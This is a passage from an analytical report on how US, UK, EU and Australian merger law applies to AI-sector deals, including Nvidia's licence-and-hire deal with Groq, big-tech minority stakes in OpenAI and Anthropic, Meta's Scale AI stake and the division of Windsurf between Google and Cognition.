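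Nvidia may also have wanted the engineers quickly, because it brings out new chips about once a year. In the Canon case, FTC staff did not accept a similarly harmless-sounding reason, Toshiba's need for quick cash, as an excuse. A company that defends a licence by saying a merger would have taken too long therefore comes close to admitting that it chose the licence to avoid reporting a merger. The best evidence of Nvidia's reasons would be board papers and emails, especially any that show whether it first considered buying the whole company and why it decided not to, but none of these are public.

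The second part of the case looks harder. If the authorities disregard the form of the Groq deal, they have to name the securities or assets that Nvidia really acquired. This was easy in earlier cases. In the 1980s some investors had an investment bank buy shares in a takeover target, under an agreement that allowed the bank to sell them to the investor later or the investor to demand them. Neither the bank nor the investor held enough shares to have to file. The government treated the bank as the investor's agent and added the holdings together, and the investors settled. One of them, Donald Trump, paid $750,000 in 1988. The Groq deal has no block of shares that an authority could attribute to Nvidia.

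HSF Kramer lists the features that gave the old schemes away:

- an intermediary with no economic interest of its own
- payment of nearly the whole price before the parties file
- ownership that changes hands again after clearance
- an early transfer of risk to the buyer
- a series of steps that would have required a filing if the parties had taken them all at once

The law firm finds none of these features in a typical licence-and-hire deal. That seems right, but most of them are signs of a hidden share purchase that will be revealed later. They will be absent from any deal in which the buyer never intends to take the shares, whatever the buyer's purpose.

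FTC staff could also withdraw their informal view of non-exclusive licences, as they did with their advice on special dividends. A special dividend paid before a sale can shrink the target until it is too small for the parties to have to file. In 2003 the staff advised that a special dividend could never be an avoidance device, but after the Canon case they withdrew that advice and said they would look at each dividend in context. Nvidia could fairly object to being penalised for relying on the old view of licences, so the change would matter mainly for later deals.

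The FTC is still willing to invoke the principle behind the rule. In November 2025 it wrote to the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk about its plan to pay $6 billion for shares in Metsera, a developer of weight-loss drugs, before filing for antitrust review. The FTC compared the plan to Canon's purchase and warned that companies cannot avoid review by splitting an acquisition into steps. Pfizer, which had filed and received clearance for its own bid, eventually bought Metsera.

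Even if Nvidia lost completely, it might pay very little. The maximum penalty under the HSR Act was $53,088 per day for each violator as of January 2025. If the violation began on the day of the announcement and continued into early December 2026, the maximum would be about $18 million, or 0.1% of the price. Nvidia's net income in the quarter to July 2026 was $59.7 billion, or about $18 million every forty minutes. A penalty of that size would not deter a company that expects a long review or a lawsuit to block its deal.

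### The response in Washington

According to Mintz, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also said in the January 2026 Bloomberg interview that no single rule could determine when a deal for talent becomes a reportable acquisition. He mentioned possible guidance but doubted that formal rulemaking was the best solution. That makes an AI version of the drug rule unlikely for now.

On 4 February three Democratic senators, Warren, Blumenthal and Ron Wyden, wrote to the FTC and the DOJ about the Groq deal, Google's deal with Windsurf and Meta's with Scale AI (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They called the deals "de facto mergers" and asked the agencies to block or reverse any that broke antitrust law. They also quoted Rule 801.90 but replaced its references to the HSR Act with "[antitrust law]", which makes the rule look much broader than it is. The rule concerns only the duty to file, and an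 authority that wants to reverse a deal because it harms competition has to use section 7 of the Clayton Act.

In March the acting head of the DOJ's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, called such deals a "red flag". Warren and Blumenthal then wrote to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saying the company had "effectively acquired Groq in all but name" and asking him to explain the deal's structure by 3 April.

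The most useful evidence in *Warren, Blumenthal Question Whether NVIDIA's $20 Billion Groq Deal is Attempt* (2026), from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, concerns OpenAI. OpenAI had reportedly considered using Groq's chips for some of its inference work. After the Nvidia deal the talks were "shut down", and OpenAI agreed to buy more chips from Nvidia. If this account is accurate, a large customer lost an alternative supplier, which is a more concrete harm than anyone has shown in the Inflection case.

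The DOJ had started its own investigation soon after the December announcement, but this became public only in September. According to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), the department has sent Nvidia a formal request for information and could seek a fine, but is unlikely to try to unwind the deal. If the deal stands, Nvidia would keep both the licence and the engineers.

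The inquiry into Nvidia's deal with Groq is at least the fourth American inquiry into a licence-and-hire deal. The FTC looked into Microsoft's deal with Inflection and, informally, Amazon's deal with Adept, and the DOJ has been investigating Google's deal with Character.AI. None of the four inquiries has led to a public enforcement case, so no court has decided whether Rule 801.90 can apply to such a deal.

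### Enfabrica, Poolside and Hugging Face

Nvidia has made other deals like the one with Groq. In September 2025 it licensed technology from Enfabrica, a start-up whose systems connect large numbers of AI chips. The senators consider that deal an earlier reverse acqui-hire. Nvidia also paid $6 billion to license the "model factory" of Poolside, an AI developer, and hired 109 of its staff. Stanciuc thinks the repetition makes it harder to treat each deal as an isolated commercial decision. It suggests that Nvidia knew what this deal structure would achieve, including that there would be no filing. But a company that simply preferred to take teams and technology without the rest of the business would also make such deals more than once.

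Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face is a good comparison because its $12.9 billion price is close to the $13.0 billion that Nvidia paid when the Groq deal closed. Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face in September 2026 and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to Stan. While Hugging Face is still independent, the DOJ is examining whether Nvidia could use the platform to hurt its rivals. By contrast, Nvidia had closed the Groq deal and paid most of the price by 25 January 2026, about a month after the announcement, and Groq's founder left for Nvidia before an investigation had got very far.

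Nvidia has an obvious commercial reason for the difference. Hugging Face's value lies in its platform and the developers who use it, and Nvidia could not get those by licensing software and hiring engineers. On this view, Nvidia chose each deal's form to suit what it wanted.

A less flattering explanation is that Groq competed with Nvidia in chips and Hugging Face does not, so Nvidia had more to fear from a review of Groq. Nvidia had already abandoned a $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022 after the FTC sued to block it, so it knew a review could end a deal. Both explanations fit the public facts, and Nvidia's internal documents would be the best evidence for choosing between them.

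### Whether the deal harmed competition

Kazimirov, who criticised the 2024 deals as quasi-mergers, considers the case against Nvidia's deal with Groq stronger. Groq was in its tenth year, expected $500 million in revenue and reportedly had no plans to sell. It sold an alternative to Nvidia's chips to the same customers. Inflection might plausibly have declined without a deal, but that is harder to believe of Groq.

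Kazimirov also acknowledges that Groq's engineers might help Nvidia make inference faster and ease a shortage of memory chips. On 16 March 2026 Nvidia announced an inference processor that incorporates Groq's technology and can reportedly speed up AI processing by as much as 35 times. Announcing this product within three months of the deal suggests that Nvidia did not intend to shelve Groq's design. Customers can still lose from a deal that improves the product if they no longer have a second supplier to bargain with.

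Nvidia called the Groq story "a prime example of the American system working as designed" and said it benefited innovation, entrepreneurs and consumers. Stanciuc points out that this defends the outcome but doesn't explain the deal's structure. The fuller defence is based on workers' freedom, Groq's survival and investors' returns.

The argument from workers' freedom to change jobs is strong, but it covers only part of the deal. California, where Groq is based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so Ross and the others could have left for Nvidia at any time. An authority that tried to stop them would be restricting people who had done nothing wrong. Nvidia also paid $17 billion for an arrangement in which the founder, the president and the core engineers moved together, with Groq's consent and a licence to the technology they had built.

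Kazimirov asks why a simple licence was not enough, since it would have given Nvidia the technology and left Groq with the people it needed to compete. A chip design is probably hard to develop further without the engineers who made it, which would explain why Nvidia wanted more than a licence. But that explanation undercuts the defenders' claim that Groq's technology remains available to everyone. If Nvidia needed the engineers to make good use of the licence, another licensee would need them too, and they now work for Nvidia.

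Investors fund start-ups, including those that challenge Nvidia, partly because they may be able to sell them to a large company. If such sales became slower or less certain, there might be fewer challengers. But an ordinary purchase would also have paid Groq's investors, and the agencies let most reported deals through. A licence is better for investors mainly when a merger would have met long delays or a lawsuit, and those deals tend to raise the most serious competition problems.

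Kazimirov still thinks the government is unlikely to intervene, partly because it is hard to say what a court should order. He had proposed that Google and Microsoft each give up some influence over Anthropic or OpenAI for every smaller developer they absorbed. Nvidia has no similar influence over a rival chip maker that it could give up in exchange for keeping Groq's engineers.

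## Minority stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Scale AI

Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic, but none of them has bought the developer it finances. A typical partnership combines funding that can convert into shares, an agreement to supply computing power, permission to distribute the developer's models and a right to discuss major decisions with its managers. Unlike a licence-and-hire deal, a minority stake leaves the developer's staff and know-how in place. It gives the investor a share of the profits and perhaps some influence over how the developer runs its business.

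### Degrees of influence

An investor can gain influence through votes, contracts or dependence. In a British company, anyone with more than a quarter of the votes can block a special resolution, which needs 75%. A contract can require the investor's consent before the company sells to certain customers. If a developer can't train its next model without an investor's chips, it has good reason not to upset that investor, even if the investor has no formal rights.

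UK merger law recognises three levels of control. A controlling interest means outright voting control. De facto control means one company can determine another's policy, which covers its strategy and market behaviour. Material influence means the first company can affect that policy without determining it. Moving up a level can count as a new merger.

The EU's test, decisive influence, is closer to de facto control. An investor usually has decisive influence if it can appoint most of the board or veto the budget, the business plan or the choice of senior managers. Vetoes that only protect the value of an investment are not enough. The American HSR Act does not distinguish levels of influence in this way.

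The table applies the three laws to the instruments in the AI partnerships, taking each one alone.

| Instrument | US: HSR Act | UK: material influence | EU: decisive influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | Do not count | Can contribute | Not enough |
| Convertible notes | Count only on conversion into voting shares | Can contribute if the developer depends on the money | Not normally before conversion |
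| Profit rights | Count in an unincorporated company from 50% | Can contribute | Not enough |
| Board observer seat | Does not count | Can contribute | Not enough |
| Cloud-purchase commitment | Does not count | Counts if it creates dependence | Only in rare cases, alongside a structural link such as shares |
| Exclusivity | Counts only if it amounts to a fully exclusive licence | Counts if it creates dependence | As for cloud purchases |
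| Consultation rights | Do not count | Can contribute | Not enough without a veto |

Under the HSR rules, a voting security is one that lets its holder vote for directors, now or after conversion. A share that can never carry such a vote falls outside the definition, whatever it costs. An investor can also buy convertible notes without filing, but may have to file before converting them into voting shares. Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers any part of a company's "stock or other share capital", so the agencies could still challenge a non-voting stake in court.

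An unincorporated company, such as a limited liability company (LLC), has no shares, so a separate rule covers rights to its profits. An investor has to consider filing only if it gains a right to at least half of the profits, or half of the assets if the company dissolves. OpenAI's business was an LLC when Microsoft invested $10 billion in January 2023. According to press reports at the time, Microsoft would receive 75% of the profits until it recovered its money and 49% after that. Bloomberg reported later that year that Microsoft had not filed because it did not believe the investment gave it control under US law.

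A board observer can attend meetings and read the papers but cannot vote. Microsoft gained the right to appoint one at OpenAI's parent non-profit in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. Before that, one person had sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, according to the FTC staff study *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Under the HSR rules, a contractual right to choose directors counts as control only if it covers at least half the board.

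The American treatment of exclusivity is narrow. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology would apparently not count as exclusive under the FTC staff's test, because OpenAI keeps identical rights for itself, even though no other company can have them.

### Four British decisions

The CMA examined four AI partnerships between late 2023 and March 2025 and concluded, for differing reasons, that it could not review any of them.

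| Partnership and decision date | Stake | Main rights | Test not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral, May 2024 | €15 million in convertible bonds, under 1% if converted | Non-exclusive distribution, Mistral's commitment to use Microsoft's cloud | Material influence |
| Amazon and Anthropic, September 2024 | $4 billion in notes convertible into non-voting shares | Consultation, notice of a possible takeover, role as main cloud provider | Turnover and share of supply |
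| Google and Anthropic, November 2024 | Non-voting shares and notes convertible into more of them | Consultation, non-exclusive computing and distribution | Material influence (turnover was also too low) |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, March 2025 | More than $13 billion, with capped profit rights | Technology licence, partly exclusive supply of computing, investor protections | A rise from material influence to de facto control |

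Mistral, a French developer, was the easiest case. Microsoft's bonds were part of a €120 million issue, and Microsoft had no board seat or special veto. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) also explains that a supply contract can confer material influence without any shares if it makes the developer so dependent on the supplier that the supplier can influence its commercial policy. Exclusivity would suggest such dependence, as would terms restricting how the developer sells its technology. Mistral was not dependent on Microsoft because it got most of its computing elsewhere and sold its models through several other platforms.

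MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* criticised this dependency test as so vague that it could cast suspicion on almost any large technology company's investment in an AI developer. This is partly fair, because the CMA didn't specify how much computing a developer can buy from one supplier without being considered dependent on it. But a published limit, such as half of a developer's computing, would encourage companies to sign contracts for 49% to avoid meeting the test.

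Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic raised a more serious question about influence, which the CMA left undecided because the deal was too small for UK review. Amazon could consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. It also had a right to be told of any potential change of control in time to make a counter-offer, according to the summary of the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC*. That right could discourage other bidders, who would know that Amazon might outbid them. The CMA's full decision, *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), accepted that such consultation rights could contribute to material influence.

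Anthropic's UK turnover was below the limit, then £70 million. The CMA also tried various categories of goods and services, and various ways of measuring them, but found none in which Amazon and Anthropic together had a 25% share. Unlike Microsoft in the Inflection case, Amazon evidently had no large share of anything its partner also supplied.

The result might be different today, because the 33% test that took effect in January 2025 does not require the two businesses to overlap. Amazon could plausibly meet that test through its position in online retail and cloud computing. The CMA would then have to decide whether Amazon's rights over Anthropic gave it material influence.

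The CMA did decide the question for Google, whose parent company is Alphabet, in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). Google had no votes and no board seat. It had consultation rights, but so did other investors, whose interests might not match Google's. The CMA read a large number of internal documents and found no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google in setting its commercial policy. Contact between the companies was frequent but mostly technical.

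Anthropic bought most of its computing from Amazon and some from Google, sold its models through both companies' platforms and its own, and raised money from many investors. The CMA thought Anthropic used more than one supplier to avoid depending on any one of them. Structuring deals to protect a company's independence can therefore also put its investors outside merger law.

Google's consultation rights were in a side letter that the companies first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of it only in April 2024, through its inquiry into Amazon. The CMA normally has four months to refer a completed merger for an in-depth investigation, but the period does not start until the deal's material facts are public or the CMA has been told of them. Without that rule, companies could put the most important terms in a private letter and wait for the deadline to pass.

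### Why Microsoft's influence over OpenAI was not a new merger

The CMA opened its OpenAI inquiry after the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman, and then offered a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted one. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. By the evening of 21 November OpenAI had announced that Altman would return with a mostly new board.

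These events suggested that Microsoft might be able to decide who ran OpenAI. The CMA read both companies' internal documents and concluded in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft had been influential but had not driven events. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the dismissal and little direct contact with the board. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's help, but the executives and staff had also applied pressure.

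Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI since its first investment, of $1 billion, in 2019. This admission helped its case because by 2023 it was too late for the CMA to review that investment, and the CMA could act only if Microsoft had since moved from material influence to de facto control. The CMA had not investigated in 2019, when OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, it sent the CMA a briefing note, and the CMA again decided not to investigate because it thought the level of influence had not changed.

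Material influence ranges from barely significant to just short of control, and an investor can move within that range without creating a new merger. The CMA found that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI. Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder, the main supplier of computing and a licensee to align OpenAI's plans with its own. But OpenAI had found new investors and computing suppliers and made deals that did not suit Microsoft, so Microsoft was not determining OpenAI's policy.

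The finding about 2019 had let the CMA count ChatGPT towards Microsoft's share in the Inflection case, but here it left the CMA without jurisdiction. An investor that takes a stake while a start-up is small can therefore pass the lowest level of control before any authority has reason to investigate. Nothing published suggests that Microsoft planned this in 2019, when OpenAI had no commercial product in Britain. The German authority missed the same step for a similar reason. It concluded in November 2023 that OpenAI had not had substantial operations in Germany when Microsoft first invested.

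The partnership also changed while the CMA was examining it. Microsoft gave up its observer seat and, in January 2025, loosened its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing. For most new capacity it kept only a right of first refusal, which meant OpenAI had to offer it the work before going elsewhere. The CMA gave particular weight to this change, so its decision leaves open whether Microsoft had de facto control earlier. The CMA spent 15 months on preliminary inquiries. The timetable in its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) shows that it launched the formal case on 4 March 2025 and closed it the next day.

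OpenAI also changed its account. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control, but in September 2024 it made a new submission about Microsoft's position over five critical inputs, with examples of how Microsoft had used that position. The two companies were by then negotiating over OpenAI's future structure, so OpenAI had a reason to emphasise Microsoft's power. The CMA's reading of internal emails and strategy papers is better evidence than either company's submissions.

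European regulators reached a similar result but published less of their reasoning. Fortune (2024) reported that they saw no need for a formal investigation because the partnership fell short of a takeover. The EU sets a higher threshold, which even a high degree of material influence does not meet.

### What the FTC found in the contracts

The FTC used its power to demand information from companies to study the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. It issued its orders in January 2024 and published the staff report a year later. The report describes terms that the CMA blacked out of its decisions, but usually does not identify the partnership they come from, so outsiders cannot match most of them to a particular decision.

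The investors required the developers to spend much of the money on the investors' own cloud services. According to press reports the FTC collected, Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. Amazon had invested $8 billion, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud, not counting any commitment tied to Amazon's latest $4 billion investment. FTC staff call this circular spending and suggest that it may reduce the investor's possible losses. One cloud company noted in an internal document that it could use the data centres itself or rent them to others if its partner ran out of money.

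These commitments also make it harder for the developer to leave. Its software may work only with the supplier's chips, and moving to another cloud takes time. OpenAI began moving its services to Microsoft's cloud after July 2019 and was apparently still doing so 17 months later. At least one partnership effectively barred the developer from releasing a new model through its own service before it was available on the investor's cloud.

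The cloud companies also learned much about developers that compete with them. At least one received confidential financial information under its contract, and one saw weekly revenue trends. At least one had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. Engineers from one company could also work inside the other. Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation."

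None of the three merger laws covers access to information on its own. If Google knew Anthropic's plans in detail but could not change them, it would not meet a test based on influence over policy. The information could still help a cloud company build competing products or decide where to put its next data centre. An authority worried about that would have to rely on the law against anti-competitive agreements or, in the US, argue that the investment itself breaks section 7.

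The FTC staff listed "areas to watch", such as smaller developers' access to chips and the cost of changing suppliers, but did not claim to have shown any harm to competition. Andrew Ferguson, who became FTC chair days after the report appeared, supported its publication but rejected the section on areas to watch as speculation. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry. This is a fair criticism of the forecasts, but it doesn't affect the findings about the contracts, which Ferguson considered valuable.

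### The case for minority stakes

The investors say their money creates competition. An Amazon spokesperson said the company was "helping to spur entry and competition in generative AI", as Computing's *CMA clears Amazon’s £3bn investment into AI start-up Anthropic* reported. Microsoft told CNBC, in a story carried by NBC Boston, that investment and partnership are "essential to new players in the AI economy".

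This is a strong argument. A frontier AI developer needs billions of dollars and huge numbers of chips before it earns much revenue, and few companies can supply both. OpenAI and Anthropic used such support from Google, Microsoft and Amazon to build products that compete with those companies' own. Even Ferguson, a critic of the largest technology companies, thought AI might be the most significant challenge to their dominance so far. If authorities had treated every such investment as a merger, some of the money might have come later or not at all, and buying the developers outright would have left them less independent.

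The argument is weaker as a defence of particular terms, such as exclusivity. Anthropic raised money from two competing cloud companies without making either its only supplier, which suggests that a developer can sometimes get funding without accepting exclusivity. OpenAI accepted exclusivity in 2019, when it was much smaller and had fewer alternatives.

A stake can also reduce competition without giving the investor any influence. The New York Times reported in March 2025, based on court filings, that Google owned 14% of Anthropic. With that stake, if Google won a customer that would have brought Anthropic $100 in profit, its shares in Anthropic would lose about $14 in value, so it has less reason to compete. The effect is modest at 14% but grows with the stake. It is the same whether or not the shares carry votes, so a filing rule based on votes does not capture it.

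### Meta and Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for about 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, and hired Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's work on advanced AI. The deal valued Scale at about $29 billion, roughly twice its valuation a year earlier. A few colleagues moved to Meta with Wang, but he kept a seat on Scale's board.

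The shares reportedly have no voting rights. If so, the HSR Act's main test did not cover the purchase. The job offers were not assets, so the test did not cover them either. A non-voting stake of 60% would have been treated the same way as the 49% stake. Staying below half matters more for other purposes, such as assuring Scale's customers that it is still independent.

Not all of those customers were convinced. Scale also worked for Meta's competitors, and that work could reveal what they were trying to build. Within days of the deal, OpenAI said it was winding down its work with Scale, and Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. In July Scale cut about 14% of its staff. Scale's independence suffered because customers feared what Meta might learn, a harm that counting votes would not have detected.

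British law would be better suited to reviewing such a deal. The CMA could consider the size of the stake, Meta's importance as a customer and the fact that a member of Scale's board now works for Meta. Together these could plausibly amount to material influence, although the deal would still have to meet one of the size tests. Under the reasoning in the Inflection case, the hiring alone would probably not count as a merger, since most of Scale's workforce stayed. EU law would require something more, such as a Meta veto over Scale's budget or business plan.

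### Ownership in late 2026 and reform in Britain

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Microsoft held about 27% after the restructuring, and OpenAI's non-profit held about 26%. Both stakes are probably smaller now because OpenAI has since raised more money. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Because OpenAI's business is now a corporation, the HSR rules on voting securities apply to any further voting shares that Microsoft buys. In Britain, the CMA would still have to find that Microsoft had de facto control of OpenAI before it could review the partnership as a merger.

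In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. The deal gave all three of the largest American cloud companies an interest in Anthropic. This reduces Anthropic's dependence on any one of them, but it is still financed by companies that sell competing models.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and the Associated Press reported a value of about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. The HSR threshold of $133.9 million is less than 0.01% of that value. A large investor would not have to file simply for keeping non-voting shares, but if it could exchange them for voting ones, almost any meaningful exchange would require a filing unless an exemption applied.

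The British government promised in March 2025 to consult on making the material-influence and share-of-supply tests more certain, and it opened the consultation in January 2026. The CMA's guidance currently lists possible sources of influence, but the list is not exhaustive.

A closed list would answer MLex's complaint, since investors could check their contracts against it. But if the list covered only votes, board seats and vetoes, and left out dependence on a supplier, a cloud company could gain influence through computing contracts and stay outside the test. A closed list of measures for share of supply could also have prevented the CMA from reviewing the Inflection deal, where it relied on visits to chatbot websites. Narrower tests would not have changed any of the four partnership decisions, because the CMA found that it lacked jurisdiction even under the broad ones.

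## Windsurf, one company divided between two buyers

OpenAI's $3 billion deal to buy Windsurf, a start-up with about 250 employees that made an AI coding assistant, lapsed in 2025, partly because of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. Google then licensed Windsurf's technology and hired about 40 of its staff. Three days later, Cognition, a smaller start-up, agreed to buy the rest of the company. Merger laws have rules for buyers that split one purchase into several, but these rules combine only purchases by the same buyer, so they never count Google's part of Windsurf together with Cognition's.

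### From one buyer to two

Bloomberg reported the OpenAI agreement in early May. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, promised a big announcement for the next day, but it never came. According to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*, the deal failed partly because Microsoft, which owns the competing coding assistant GitHub Copilot, would have gained access to Windsurf's intellectual property through its relationship with OpenAI. On 11 July, OpenAI confirmed that its exclusive negotiation period had expired, which left Windsurf free to deal with others (Garfinkle, 2025, *OpenAI's $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses*).

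Google announced its own deal that same Friday. Cai, Hu and Lamba reported in *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal* that Google was paying $2.4 billion in fees for a non-exclusive licence. Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the research staff went to Google DeepMind to work mainly on Gemini. According to Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025), Google said it had taken no stake but would not discuss the money. The reported sums therefore come from unnamed people who knew about the deal.

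Not all of the $2.4 billion seems to have been a licence fee. Temkin (2025), in *More details emerge on how Windsurf’s VCs and founders got paid*, reported that half went to Windsurf's investors and half was pay for the employees Google hired, much of it for the two founders. The investors had put in about $243 million, so they got back between four and five times their money, and they also kept their shares. Greenoaks, which owned 20% of Windsurf, reportedly received about $500 million, close to the $480 million its stake would have been worth if Google had bought the whole company for $2.4 billion.

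Many employees did worse. An ordinary buyer pays employees for their shares and often lets them earn the rest sooner. Windsurf employees who had joined in the year before the Google deal got no payout from it. Even some of the people Google hired lost their share grants and had to start a new four-year wait for Google stock.

After the Google deal, Windsurf still had its product, about 200 people and more than $100 million in cash. Several of Temkin's sources said the cash could have paid all the remaining employees at Google's price per share, but they disagreed about whether the company could have survived the payout.

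*Cognition AI to Acquire Windsurf After Google Licensing Deal* reports that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, first called Windsurf after 5 p.m. that Friday. The two companies had signed an agreement by Monday 14 July, according to Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Windsurf. Cognition promised every remaining employee a financial share in the sale.

Windsurf's customers, including at least 350 businesses, kept the product under a new owner. The sale also ended a dispute with Anthropic, which had withdrawn its Claude models from Windsurf while OpenAI was trying to buy the company. VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition* quotes Jeff Wang, the interim chief executive, as saying "we're friends with Anthropic again".

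| | OpenAI (planned) | Google | Cognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported price | $3 billion | $2.4 billion | About $250 million |
| Staff | All | About 40, including the founders | About 200 |
| Technology | Ownership | Non-exclusive licence | Ownership, subject to Google's licence |
| Product, brand and customers | Yes | No | Yes |
| US merger filing | Required | Apparently not required | Depends on Cognition's size |

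In July 2025, the HSR threshold for reporting a deal was $126.4 million, and the size of the parties did not matter for deals above $505.8 million. OpenAI would therefore have had to report its purchase of Windsurf. Google paid for a non-exclusive licence and to hire people, and FTC staff count neither as acquiring an asset.

Cognition's purchase fell between the two figures, if Temkin's estimate of $250 million is right. In that range, whether a filing was required also depended on the size of the parties. Windsurf was big enough on its cash alone, but Cognition would probably have needed sales or assets of at least $252.9 million, and its accounts are not public. Cognition may therefore have had to file, even though Google paid nearly ten times as much and did not have to. HSR filings are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether Cognition made one.

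Windsurf was too small to meet the EU's turnover tests, whoever bought it. Its annualised revenue was $82 million worldwide, and the main test requires €250 million in the EU alone.

### Who counts as one buyer

An aggregation rule adds together linked companies or deals before a law's threshold applies. The HSR rules first combine companies, treating an ultimate parent entity (one that no other entity controls) and everything it controls, directly or indirectly, as a single "person". Under the FTC's definitions, control generally starts at half of the voting shares, the board seats or, in a partnership, the profits.

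Under these definitions, an investor can control a partnership while receiving less than half of its profits. Suppose an investor is entitled to half the profits of each of two partnerships, and each of those is entitled to a third of the profits of another partnership. The investor receives half of two-thirds, or one third, of that last partnership's profits. But because it controls the first two partnerships, their full two-thirds share counts as its own, so it controls the last one too.

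If two companies each own half of a joint venture, both are its ultimate parents, and both have to count what it buys. The rules also combine the holdings of spouses and their minor children. They make an exception for governments by treating two companies that the same foreign state controls as separate persons, so each can buy part of a target without counting the other's part.

Google, its DeepMind division and any new company it might set up all belong to one person, presumably Google's parent, Alphabet. A new subsidiary would not help Google here, though new subsidiaries have at times helped companies get around export controls. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Section 801.2* (2010) also covers a buyer that acquires shares or assets through agents or others acting for it. If Cognition had bought the rest of Windsurf on Google's behalf, the purchase would have counted as Google's. The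 timing of Cognition's first call suggests it was acting for itself.

### One purchase in three parts

Suppose a large company wants a business that costs $300 million and has sales of €300 million in the EU and A$12 million in Australia. It buys the business in three parts of $100 million, each below the current HSR threshold of $133.9 million. Assume the buyer and seller are big enough to meet the other tests.

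If the parts are blocks of shares in one company, the buyer must add the shares it already holds, however long ago it bought them, to the ones it is about to buy. The second block brings the total to $200 million, so the buyer must file before completing that purchase.

If the parts are sets of assets, such as patents and equipment, the buyer adds only what it has bought or agreed to buy from the same seller in the previous 180 days, as Mondaq's *Amendments to HSR Premerger Notification Rules Take Effect* explains. If the first two agreements are 120 days apart, the total is $200 million and the buyer has to file, but purchases 200 days apart are counted separately. The buyer also doesn't count assets it has since sold to an unrelated company, according to an example in LegalFix's copy of the rule, *Section 801.13*.

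When a buyer acquires both shares and assets, the order matters, even though the buyer ends up with the same things either way. A buyer that acquires the shares first generally has to add the two together, but one that acquires the assets first doesn't, as an example in the copy of the rules at CustomsMobile shows.

The widest gap opens when the seller puts each third of the business into its own subsidiary and the buyer takes over one whole subsidiary at a time. According to the FTC's overview of aggregation, a buyer never adds in controlling interests it previously acquired from the same seller. The first subsidiary now belongs to the buyer, so it is no longer a holding in the seller. The buyer can therefore make three separate purchases of $100 million without filing. To count the full $300 million, an authority would have to show that the three sales were one transaction, or use Rule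 801.90 and prove that the parties split the sale to avoid filing.

The EU Merger Regulation closes that gap for two years. Article 5(2) treats deals between the same parties within two years as one concentration, which arises on the date of the last deal. Each part of the business has €100 million in EU sales, below the required €250 million, but the third brings the total to €300 million. The buyer must then notify all three deals together, including the two it has already completed. An authority does not have to prove why the parties split the sale.

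Australia has required companies to notify larger mergers in advance since 1 January 2026. A buyer must add the target's Australian sales to those of businesses in the same line that its group acquired in the previous three years, leaving out the very smallest, even if the sellers were different. If the buyer's group has at least A$500 million in Australian sales, it must notify once the acquired sales reach A$10 million. Each part in the example has A$4 million in sales, so the third brings the total to A$12 million. The rule also covers a large company that buys up an industry one small competitor at a time, which American and European rules generally don't cover because each competitor has a different owner.

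### What the totals leave out

If three unrelated companies each bought a third of that business, none would have an earlier purchase to add, and none would have to file in the US, the EU or Australia. The European Commission's guidance on jurisdiction normally treats each buyer's part as a separate concentration when several buyers agree in advance to divide a company among themselves.

Merger law is mainly concerned with the market power a buyer gains, and a company divided among several buyers may leave more competition than one sold whole to its largest rival. Authorities sometimes require such a division before they clear a merger. Division becomes a problem when the part that matters most for future competition goes to a dominant firm and the part that the law measures goes elsewhere. Windsurf's founders and leading researchers went to Google, but Cognition bought the product that generated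 Windsurf's revenue, so a turnover test would have assigned almost all of the company to Cognition.

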